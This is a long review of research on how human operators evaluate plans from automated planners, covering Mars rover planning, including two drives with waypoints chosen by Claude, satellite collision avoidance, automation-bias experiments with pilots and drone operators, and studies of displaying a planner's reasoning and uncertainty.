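Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six concerned failed activities, and none made the team stop using the planner. The team found far more of the problems in ground checks than on the rover.

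The mission has returned to the old method only for technical reasons, such as when the Sun blocks communication with Mars. Chien treats this as proof that operators' trust was justified. It is good evidence that operators relied on the new method, and the low number of failures suggests they were reasonable to do so. But going back would have been expensive, because JPL had planned the change so that it wouldn't have to maintain two ways of working. The evidence also comes from JPL staff, whose accounts include no questionnaire on trust.

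The planner has saved energy on the rover, but the team still took an average of 6.5 hours to plan each day in early 2025, against a goal of five. The model on the ground makes conservative forecasts that underestimate the battery's charge. The team therefore plans less than the rover could do, and some of the saved energy is wasted once the battery is full. Operators also can't assume that the rover followed the plan they sent, so new software reconstructs each day's timetable from the rover's data.

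### The drives that a language model planned

MAPGEN, Copilot and the onboard planner all follow methods that engineers wrote. In December 2025, JPL tried using a machine-learning model to plan rover drives on Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives for which Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose these points, spacing them no more than 100 metres apart.

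Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a continuous path with waypoints for the Perseverance rover. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure they were compatible with its flight software. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

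JPL didn't say in its announcement whether engineers changed any waypoints, how many routes they rejected or how long the work took. According to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026), the aim was to reduce the time human drivers spend mapping routes, so the team saved no time if checking Claude's route took as long as drawing one.

#### How much of the driving was Claude's?

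Perseverance does much of its own steering between waypoints. In its standard autonomous mode, it maps the ground ahead and avoids obstacles and zones that human planners have marked as forbidden. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, although their breakdown by mode puts this mode's share at about 75%. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover evaluating several paths as it went.

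A safe drive therefore shows that Claude's waypoints, the engineers' checks and the rover's obstacle avoidance worked together, but not that the waypoints would have been safe alone or were better than a person's. Comparing the distances with the 411.7 metres Perseverance had driven in one sol that June doesn't show this either, because how far the rover can go depends on the terrain and the time available. Two drives are also too few to reveal an occasional serious mistake.

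Some mistakes would be hard to catch before the drive. During the climb out of Jezero Crater, the human team expected one hill to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground rovers had crossed before, but the soil was so loose that several drives stopped early. Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, so it could make the same misjudgement, and a simulator that assumed firm soil would not reveal the error.

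#### Longer drives

A rover's estimate of its position also becomes less certain as it drives. People on Earth can correct the estimate, but Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* points out that this takes a full communication cycle. In February 2026, Perseverance corrected its own estimate by matching its camera images to an orbital map.

The processor used for the calculation has faulty memory, so the rover repeats it and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first full attempt, one run failed, but the next two gave identical results. This is a sensible guard against memory faults, but it wouldn't catch an error that both runs shared, such as a mistake in the map.

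### Choosing a manoeuvre to avoid a collision

Satellite operators face a smaller choice when tracking data show that a piece of debris may pass too close. A brief burn along the direction of travel slightly changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite gradually moves away from where it would have been. Over several orbits, the displacement is roughly

$$\Delta x \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in speed and $t$ is the time since the burn. To move about 2.6 kilometres, the satellite would need:

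| Time before the close pass | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 cm/s |
| 12 hours | 2 cm/s |
| 6 hours | 4 cm/s |

Burning now requires a velocity change of 1 cm/s, while burning six hours before the pass requires 4 cm/s and about four times the fuel. But waiting gives the operator better tracking data, which may show that the debris will miss. If $p$ is the chance that the satellite will still need to move, waiting requires $4p$ cm/s on average, so it saves fuel when $p$ is below 25%. A planner that displays three burns but no option to wait may leave out the best choice.

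Besides using fuel, a burn can interrupt the satellite's work or bring it closer to another object. Waiting leaves fewer ground contacts for sending the command. If the last contact before the close approach fails, the operator can't send it, so the latest safe time to decide may be one contact earlier than the time calculated from fuel alone.

STARS has no published operator study, and DASH 3's viability rating combines space problems with the others, so neither shows whether a satellite operator would pick the right burn or recognise when to wait.

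## Do operators accept good plans and reject bad ones?

Many studies report only how many plans people accepted or how much they trusted the planner. Neither figure shows whether they accepted the right ones.

### Scoring an operator's choices

Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, 80 of them good, and four operators each review all 100. In the last column, the penalty is 1 point for refusing a good plan and 5 points for accepting a bad one.

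| Operator | Good plans accepted (of 80) | Bad plans rejected (of 20) | Right decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 4 | 68 | 96 |
| Discerning | 72 | 12 | 84 | 48 |
| Discerning but cautious | 62 | 16 | 78 | 38 |

The random operator looks at none of the plans and accepts 80% of them. This rate matches the planner's 80% accuracy, but the operator is right less often than someone who accepts every plan. The discerning operator also accepts 80 of 100 plans, 72 good and 8 bad, so the acceptance rate does not distinguish the two operators.

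What separates them is the gap between the share of good plans they accept, $p_G$, and the share of bad plans they accept, $p_B$. For the random operator both shares are 0.8. For the discerning operator they are 0.9 and 0.4. Psychologists often combine the two shares into one score:

$$d' = z(p_G) - z(p_B)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The random operator scores 0 and the discerning operator scores $1.28 - (-0.25) = 1.53$.

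The cautious operator scores about 1.6, so tells good plans from bad roughly as well, but needs stronger evidence before accepting one. As a result, this operator rejects ten more good plans and four more bad ones. The cautious operator makes fewer right decisions than someone who accepts every plan, but does best of all when mistakes are weighted by severity. Scoring operators fairly therefore requires stating how much worse it is to accept a bad plan than to reject a good one.

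Accepting every plan can even work better than the discerning operator's choices, if rejecting a good plan does more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting a bad one. That might be true when an interceptor has to launch now or miss the intruder. The table also leaves out the time that checking takes.

A trust questionnaire can't show whether operators accept good plans and reject bad ones, because it usually produces one rating for the planner as a whole, not a record of which plans they accepted. An operator who accepts plans at random and one who can tell good plans from bad could both correctly say they trust the planner to be right 80% of the time.

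Researchers also need enough bad plans to estimate how often operators reject them. If an operator rejects 12 of 20 bad plans, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Researchers can include more bad plans than a real planner would produce, but participants who keep seeing bad plans may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### When the computer's route comes first

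Airline pilots took part in one of the most revealing experiments on this question. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 of them to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The planner looked for the shortest route that stayed within limits on turbulence and rain, and used no machine learning. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

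- **Sketching.** The pilot clicked out a route on a map, and the software worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set the limits and ask the planner for a route.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had the same tools, but the planner's suggestion was on the screen from the start.

On one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the planner's first suggestion was a bad one. The planner treated weather forecasts as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown and merged. A western route was much safer. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group.

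Those numbers are so small that a gap as wide as one against four would turn up about three times in ten even if the suggestion had no effect. Another flight gives much stronger evidence that suggestions influence pilots. The planner suggested a reasonable route around the north of a storm, and nine of the ten pilots in each group with access to the planner took exactly that route. Only two sketching pilots did, and six others stayed further from the storm.

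#### Why pilots accepted the poor route

Instead of simply accepting the planner's route on the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the planner's eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it grew. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

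Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this because it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. Their more useful explanation for the flight around the north of the storm was that pilots examined a route more closely when they sketched it themselves. They had to choose each leg in turn, and at one waypoint they had to zoom in on a map that showed the shorter leg running close to the forecast storm. Pilots who saw this began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

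#### The price of making people plan first

This suggests that asking operators for their own plan before showing them the computer's could help. But planning without suggestions also had drawbacks. On a third flight, the route north of a storm had tailwinds and the route south had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storm and burned 24% more fuel than the western route required, and two made six attempts before settling on a route.

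Sketching didn't fully protect pilots from the poor eastern route either, since one pilot chose it on his own. At each step he picked the waypoint that looked safest, and he never compared the whole route with the western one. The sketching group never saw a computer suggestion, so the experiment shows how people plan alone but not whether they would make good use of a suggestion that arrived after they had made their own plan.

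On a fourth flight, going north of an isolated storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots went south to be safe. Layton and colleagues didn't think anyone could say objectively which route was right, so counting either one as a mistake would have measured the pilots' tolerance for risk.

#### Brittle planners

Engineers call a planner brittle if it works well in the situations its designers expected and badly in others. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) combined the results from the 30 pilots with those from a study of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion from the computer could influence both how people assessed the situation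 and how they judged the alternatives.

If a planner misjudges the weather, the operator is supposed to catch the mistake by understanding the weather better. An operator who sees the plan first may start from the planner's view instead, which would seriously weaken this safeguard. Twenty years later, *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017) still treated brittle technology as an important research problem in fields from aviation to finance.

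### Evidence without a recommendation

Layton and colleagues suggested that the planner could offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. Layton and colleagues didn't test the idea, and they warned that pilots might consider only the routes on offer and miss a better one.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, went further in a 2023 paper that proposed "evaluative AI". The operator would name an option, and the software would give the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. On the Cheyenne flight, it might show that the eastern route avoided all forecast turbulence but ran between two severe storms, and that the western route stayed clear of the storms but had moderate turbulence near the end.

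Miller's paper argued for the approach but didn't test it. In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version in *Towards the New XAI*. People using it made more accurate decisions and followed the software less than people who received a recommendation, but they were also slightly more likely to ignore the software when it was right. That result is encouraging if accepting a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But the tests didn't involve operators choosing military or space plans, so the size of the gain could be quite different in those settings.

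The approach also depends on what information the planner uses. A planner that treats forecasts as certain would list the storms' predicted positions but not the chance that the storms would grow, which was the main reason to avoid the eastern route. Removing the recommendation would make the pilot look harder at the evidence, but the evidence would still leave out that chance.

### Distrusting a planner without fixing its plans

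*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) tested whether operators check a plan more carefully after noticing that the planner is poor. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped run the study, which used 247 online volunteers. They assigned delivery trucks to regions to earn as much revenue as possible. On each of four maps, a simulated aid proposed an assignment, which the volunteers could correct.

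The proposed assignments were worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible one. These percentages measure the quality of a single plan, whereas the 80% in the earlier example was the share of plans that were good. Most real plans are probably like the truck plans, partly right and in need of repair. The experiment therefore tests a useful skill, repairing a plan, which a choice between accepting and rejecting would not test.

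People trusted the perfect aid more than the 40% aid, and they tended to rank the better aids higher afterwards. But their final assignments were significantly worse with every imperfect aid, even the 80% one, than with the perfect aid. Frame and colleagues think people anchored on the proposal, starting from it and changing it too little.

At least part of the result has a simpler explanation than anchoring. Someone with a perfect proposal only had to approve it, while someone with a poor one had to find and repair the faults, so scores would have dropped even if nobody had anchored. No group planned without an aid, so the experiment can't show whether a 60% plan was worse than a blank map. The aid's quality also explained only 3–4% of the variation in scores on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two.

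The experiment shows convincingly that recognizing a poor aid and fixing its plan are different skills. A person can correctly sense that something is wrong with a plan without knowing which truck to move to fix it.

Participants who said they were familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the aids more and scored lower. Misplaced confidence could explain this, but the two self-ratings were closely correlated (0.74), so some participants may just have rated themselves highly on everything. The volunteers weren't professional planners, so the result doesn't suggest that real expertise harms judgement.

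#### Good and poor routes for rescue drones

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a military setting. Its 28 participants directed four or eight simulated drones that searched for tornado survivors and delivered supplies. Eleven had served in the military, and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. The software suggested flight paths, alternating between three-minute blocks of good paths and poor ones. A poor path might cross a smoke-filled no-fly zone or leave the search area. Nobody told the participants that the quality would change.

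Participants could open a suggestion and check it, or accept or reject a whole set without looking. They checked 81% of the 841 sets. Among those they didn't check, they rejected 96 and accepted 23, so they were more inclined to dismiss unread advice than to follow it. This may be because the workload was light, as Hartzler and colleagues suspect, since busier operators would have less time to look.

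After checking, people accepted an average of 0.71 good suggestions and 0.26 poor ones. These appear to be counts per block rather than percentages, so they can't be converted to a $d'$ score, but they suggest that people could at least partly tell good suggestions from poor ones. The evidence from rejections is weaker, because people rejected only slightly more poor suggestions than good ones (p = 0.058).

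The participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission. Hartzler and colleagues found that higher ratings were associated with more unchecked acceptance, but had no meaningful relationship with how well people did on the mission.

Some refusals of "good" paths may have been reasonable. The software calculated each path from the drone's current position and didn't update it as the drone flew on. If the operator accepted the path late, the drone had to fly back to the old position first. Counting every refusal of a good path as undertrust would misclassify any refusals participants made because they noticed this fault.

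### Automation bias in military decisions

Operators' trust in military automation can have fatal results. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air defence system's tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. An established organisational practice of favouring the automatic settings was also part of the cause.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine air defence incidents in the Army and Navy alongside failures in airliners and Tesla cars. They conclude that automation bias can cause knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and recommend changes to training, design and procedures. Case studies like these can show how an error happened but not how common such errors are, because investigators rarely study cases where an operator correctly overruled the machine.

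Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. Mary Cummings argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer gives an answer that seems right. An operator with two minutes to retarget a missile has little time to start looking again.

#### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly or fully obscured aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and said whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. In control rounds, they got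 no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to be wary of its advice, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. They expected people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly matched. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

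However, only 25 of the 9,016 respondents reached the top of the scale by fully answering both knowledge questions. The fall to 16% is therefore weak evidence about real experts.

The curve also shows how often people switched, but not how often switching was a mistake. In rounds with advice, the advice was correct half the time, whatever participants had heard about the adviser. Since there were only two possible answers, the advice was no better than chance and must have disagreed with people's first answers about half the time. If people switched only when the advice disagreed with them, the overall switching rate of 23% means they switched in almost half of the disagreements.

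The experiment is good evidence about who defers to a machine, but much weaker evidence that those people should have kept their own answers. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance. Someone with so little skill loses almost no accuracy by following useless advice. Participants had also heard that some of the advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training," so believing them was reasonable.

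People who had done better in practice switched less, and everyone switched more in the harder rounds. People also switched more for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, since there is no obvious reason the two groups would respond differently. But they may differ, since pilots in Riley's 1996 study relied on automation more than students did. Serving operators also have training and written procedures, and a commander will ask them why they fired.

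#### Asking officers for their opinions

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support the use of AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. An officer might do so because an opponent is building the same weapon. Such a survey can help predict whether a force will buy a planner, but not what an officer will do with a particular plan, because its questions are about technology in general.

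Refusal is also easier to misread than acceptance. People may have good reasons for passing over a plan that the software ranks first, as with MAPGEN's "plan all" command and the agents in the Behymer experiments. To show that an operator is refusing sound advice, researchers need independent evidence that it was sound for that mission.

### Failures that come without warning

A planner that is nearly always right gives its operator little practice at catching mistakes. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues observed this effect in a flight simulator in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Their 28 volunteers, whose average age was 23, classified ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. In one version, the pilot followed waypoints and the volunteer had to steer the aircraft away from enemy ships. In the other, an optimisation filter like the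 one in STARS kept the aircraft outside the enemy's weapon range.

The filter greatly reduced damage when there were many fast-moving ships. But sometimes the enemy's zones overlapped and no safe command existed. The automated pilot then flew into danger without warning, and some volunteers didn't take over. Five of the unusually high damage scores came from such failures. Volunteers who experienced one said they trusted the system less afterwards, which was more appropriate but came too late to save the aircraft.

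They may also have been less aware of the situation. In the busy missions, 70% answered an awareness question correctly without the filter and 44% with it. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves, because one asked how many red targets had appeared and the other asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at their control screens about as much with the filter as without it, but this doesn't show whether they expected anything on the screens to be wrong.

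The obvious fix is an alarm that sounds when the filter can't find a safe command. The software already detects this, and the alarm would take almost no work to add. The alarm would not help with the Cheyenne route, because the planner found a solution that met all its limits and nothing available to it indicated a problem.

#### Training people on known failures

Operators can also learn from an aid's failures during training. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who received some wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though some insufficient checking remained.

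It could also lead people to reject good plans. In the rescue-drone experiment, people who began a mission with poor suggestions later rejected more of the good ones, an average of 2.68 against 2.05 for people who began with good suggestions. They also accepted fewer good ones. After a few bad plans at the start, an operator may conclude that the planner is bad in general, which is less accurate and less useful than learning when it fails.

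Training could avoid this by pairing failures with similar cases where the planner does well. Operators of the flight planner would learn that its routes are reliable in settled weather but doubtful near storms that might grow. An operator who learned only that it sometimes picks bad routes would have to distrust every route equally. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of training, so this is only a reasonable guess.

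#### Slowing the decision

The simplest remedy is to delay the system's advice, to make people think before they accept it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who had to make meals healthier with help from an AI system. Some had to choose an answer before they saw the system's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

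Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so some operators could gain very little even if the average improves.

Operators who dislike a delay may find a way around it, such as entering the first answer that comes to mind. The lost time may matter less than it seems. Even with a compulsory thirty-second pause, the software in DASH 2 would have been about 25 times faster than people at matching a weapon to a target. The pause would also have given the operator a chance to notice an infrared weapon proposed for a target under cloud.

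## Does showing a planner's reasoning or confidence help operators judge its plan?

Pausing before a decision helps operators only if they have something to check. Transparency (showing what the planner intends, why, and what it expects to happen) could give them that. In several experiments, seeing the planner's reasons helped people reject bad plans, but in others, people who saw more information checked less or accepted more bad advice.

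### The three levels of the SAT model

Many of the military experiments build on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model divides information about a planner in a similar way. Here is one interception plan at each level, with invented details:

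| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. What the planner proposes | Send the interceptor on patrol by the northern route, arriving in 9 minutes |
| 2. Why | It arrives 4 minutes before the carrier's aircraft could, avoids restricted airspace and can refuel from the tanker afterwards |
| 3. What it expects, and how uncertain that is | The interceptor meets the intruder, refuels and returns. Chance of success 85%, less certain because the last fuel report is 15 minutes old |

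An operator who has just heard that the tanker is busy could catch the mistake at level 2 but not at level 1. The 85% at level 3 could even be falsely reassuring, because the planner calculated it assuming the tanker was free.

Chen and colleagues treat the three levels as separate kinds of information, so a display doesn't always need all of them. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If a display reveals that a planner is unreliable, trust should fall.

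Their list of possible responses includes one in which an operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one, which a simple accept-or-reject score would miss. Showing the planner's reasons might help with this too, because an operator who knows that the plan wrongly assumed a tanker was available also knows what to fix.

Graphics can also convey Level 2 information. Chen and colleagues describe a map display, suggested by Kilgore and Voshell, that draws a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could arrive and fades it if the vehicle is poorly equipped for the task. An operator could quickly see why the planner had not chosen the closest vehicle.

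### The base-defence experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on the kind of task IMPACT was designed for. Volunteers played an operator in charge of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each volunteer completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

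In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An operator who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not.

When the agent was wrong in this experiment, participants had information that its recommendation didn't reflect, so seeing its reasons could help them notice what was missing. The same display would help much less with a mistake about something the operator also didn't know, such as a faulty fuel gauge.

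In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues found that people seemed to rate an interface as less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet they performed better and relied more on its key parts. The team's 2017 paper, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warns that showing uncertainty may lower trust as well as usability. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further.

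People understandably dislike being reminded repeatedly that the planner might be wrong. Designers who relied on user ratings might therefore remove the uncertainty information, even though it may have helped people perform better.

These results come from artificial settings. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent in its base-defence task as simulated. In the 2016 experiment by Mercado's team, the agent made exactly three mistakes in every block of eight missions. Real planners are unlikely to fail so regularly, and a learned planner's explanations may be less accurate than those in a controlled experiment.

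### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that showing an agent's reasons can help a lot, but that adding one more piece of information can undo much of the benefit. Sixty people aged 18 to 32, recruited through a university, guided a simulated three-vehicle convoy while watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones.

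One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it. A third group saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the underlying information was, such as one, four or six hours. These rates come from the average number of mistakes in each group:

| What people saw | Wrong suggestions rejected | Good suggestions accepted | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 46% | 93% | 58.6 |
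| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 91% | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 56% | 94% | 61.6 |

Showing reasons greatly improved people's ability to reject bad advice but had no significant effect on how often they accepted good advice. The group that judged best also gave the lowest trust ratings, although its ratings differed significantly only from the third group's. Choosing the display with the highest trust ratings would have meant choosing the third, whose users accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as users of the second.

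Wright and colleagues suggest that the third group began to feel overwhelmed, but neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the groups. Their other explanation, ambiguity, seems more likely. A participant might know that a report was four hours old but not whether that made it too old to trust. The display could have avoided this by stating what the age implied, for example that ambushes in the area usually moved within two hours.

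The extra information didn't harm everyone. Twelve people made all 18 decisions correctly, and half of them were in the third group.

In a second experiment, participants could see possible dangers on the suggested route as well as on the current one. Showing reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice, while showing the age of the information again appeared to encourage complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. Reasons may therefore be most useful when they include information about the situation that isn't on the map.

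### Displays for a squad's robot

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), another Army study, found no clear improvement in situation awareness. Forty-five students, 15 per display, monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad. The first display showed the state of the robot's battery, communications and other resources. The second added areas of danger and safety, and the third added predictions and uncertainty.

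On four questions that all three groups could answer, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. Trust rose during the experiment only with the second display, and workload was similar with all three. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the groups scored 31%, 86% and 79%, but the first group scored low mainly because its display hadn't shown the dangers that caused the loss.

A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), had more favourable results. Participants better understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state when the display included the robot's predictions. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. Participants in both studies monitored the robot rather than choosing its plans, so the results don't show whether they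 would have rejected a bad plan.

### What airline pilots did with the odds

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues' *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* reports a NASA study of a planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. The planner scored the risks of each runway using factors such as weather, crosswind and runway length. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flight experience, each handled six scenarios with six aircraft.

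The basic display gave the recommended airport and runway. A second version added the chance of landing successfully, and a third also explained the main risks. The best available option was low-risk for half of the aircraft but had only a 40–65% chance of success for the rest.

Trust was lowest with the basic display and highest with the full explanation. Pilots checked the weather reports or approach charts behind more than 60% of recommendations with the basic display, but only 28–44% with the other two. They also looked at other airports less often, though only when the displayed risk was low:

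| What pilots saw | Looked at other airports, low risk | Looked at other airports, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 74% | 73% |
| Recommendation and chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Recommendation, chance and reasons | 37% | 78% |

Seeing the planner's estimated chance of success helped pilots decide where to spend their limited time. Adding written reasons made almost no further difference. Pilots seemed to believe the planner when it gave an option poor odds, but they didn't seem to believe it had found the best option available.

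Checking less did no harm here because the recommended airport always had the best odds according to the planner, and the study included no cases in which those odds were wrong. If the planner had failed to account for a storm and given a dangerous runway a 95% chance, the same display would have encouraged pilots to check less when they most needed to check. According to the paper's abstract, agreement with the recommendations rose with transparency, but the paper's test found no significant effect.

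The percentage also needed a clear label. A 55% chance of success referred to landing on the first attempt, and failure usually meant flying around to try again. Someone who read the other 45% as the chance of a crash would make very different decisions.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues later showed four airline dispatchers and two pilots the factors and weights behind the planner's ranking. In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver even though Denver was closer. The display showed that Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport, while Denver's was further away. Operators who thought flying time mattered more could change the weights and run the planner again.

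All six participants preferred this version and felt significantly more confident about the diversions they chose. Their ratings of how readily they would rely on the planner barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.7 out of 9. The new version also included electronic checklists, so the extra confidence may not have come from seeing the planner's reasons. Nor does greater confidence show that they chose better diversions.

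### How widely do the benefits apply?

Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields in a paper first published in 2022. They found promising evidence that showing an agent's reasoning improved situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to the agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated this information with the rest.

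How much transparency helps may depend a lot on the type of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on industrial plant control. Transparency helped in the first two, where it showed what the automation was doing to individual components. In the third, an automated agent took over whole procedures and had its own display, and the benefit disappeared. A planner that proposes a complete course of action is more like the third case.

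Research on AI advice in general is less encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They found that neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed how well a person and an AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone.

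These findings may conflict less than they seem. In the base-defence and convoy experiments, the operators had information that the agent had ignored, and the explanation helped them notice the omission. In Bansal's experiments, people and the AI read the same text. If an explanation gives operators nothing to compare with their own knowledge, it mostly makes the advice more persuasive.

A true explanation can also make a poor plan more persuasive. The flight planner in Layton's experiment could have displayed an accurate note that its poor eastern route avoided the forecast turbulence, which would have made operators more likely to accept it.

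### What can a learned planner truthfully explain?

NASA's diversion planner computed its ranking from a set of factors and weights, so an explanation that lists them is accurate, even if the weights are poor. A reinforcement-learning policy has no such list, so software must reconstruct the reasons for its choices.

One method is reward decomposition, which Zoe Juozapaitis, Anurag Koul and colleagues described in 2019. During training, the network keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of type $c$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the value of the action and its advantage over another action, $b$, are

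$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

Take the earlier example of a satellite choosing between moving in close and drifting, with a weight of 0.7 on inspection and 0.3 on fuel. Multiplying each weight by the gap between the two predicted scores gives

$$\Delta_{\text{inspection}} = 0.7 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.21, \qquad \Delta_{\text{fuel}} = 0.3 \times (-0.6 + 0.1) = -0.15$$

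The display could show that moving in scores 0.06 higher because the better inspection outweighs the extra fuel. The operator could then see that the decision is close and that a slightly higher weight on fuel would reverse it.

This explanation is accurate only if the agent chooses actions by comparing these values. Many policies turn the state directly into a command, so engineers would have to train a second model to estimate the values, and that model could misrepresent the policy. Even an accurate explanation repeats the network's errors, so if the network underestimates the fuel needed to move in, the explanation will too.

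Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested reward breakdowns in 2019 with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw the breakdown, a map of what most influenced the agent, both, or neither. Only those who saw both were significantly better than those who saw neither at describing how the agent made decisions. The experiment measured understanding of the agent, so it's unclear whether seeing both would also have helped people reject its bad moves.

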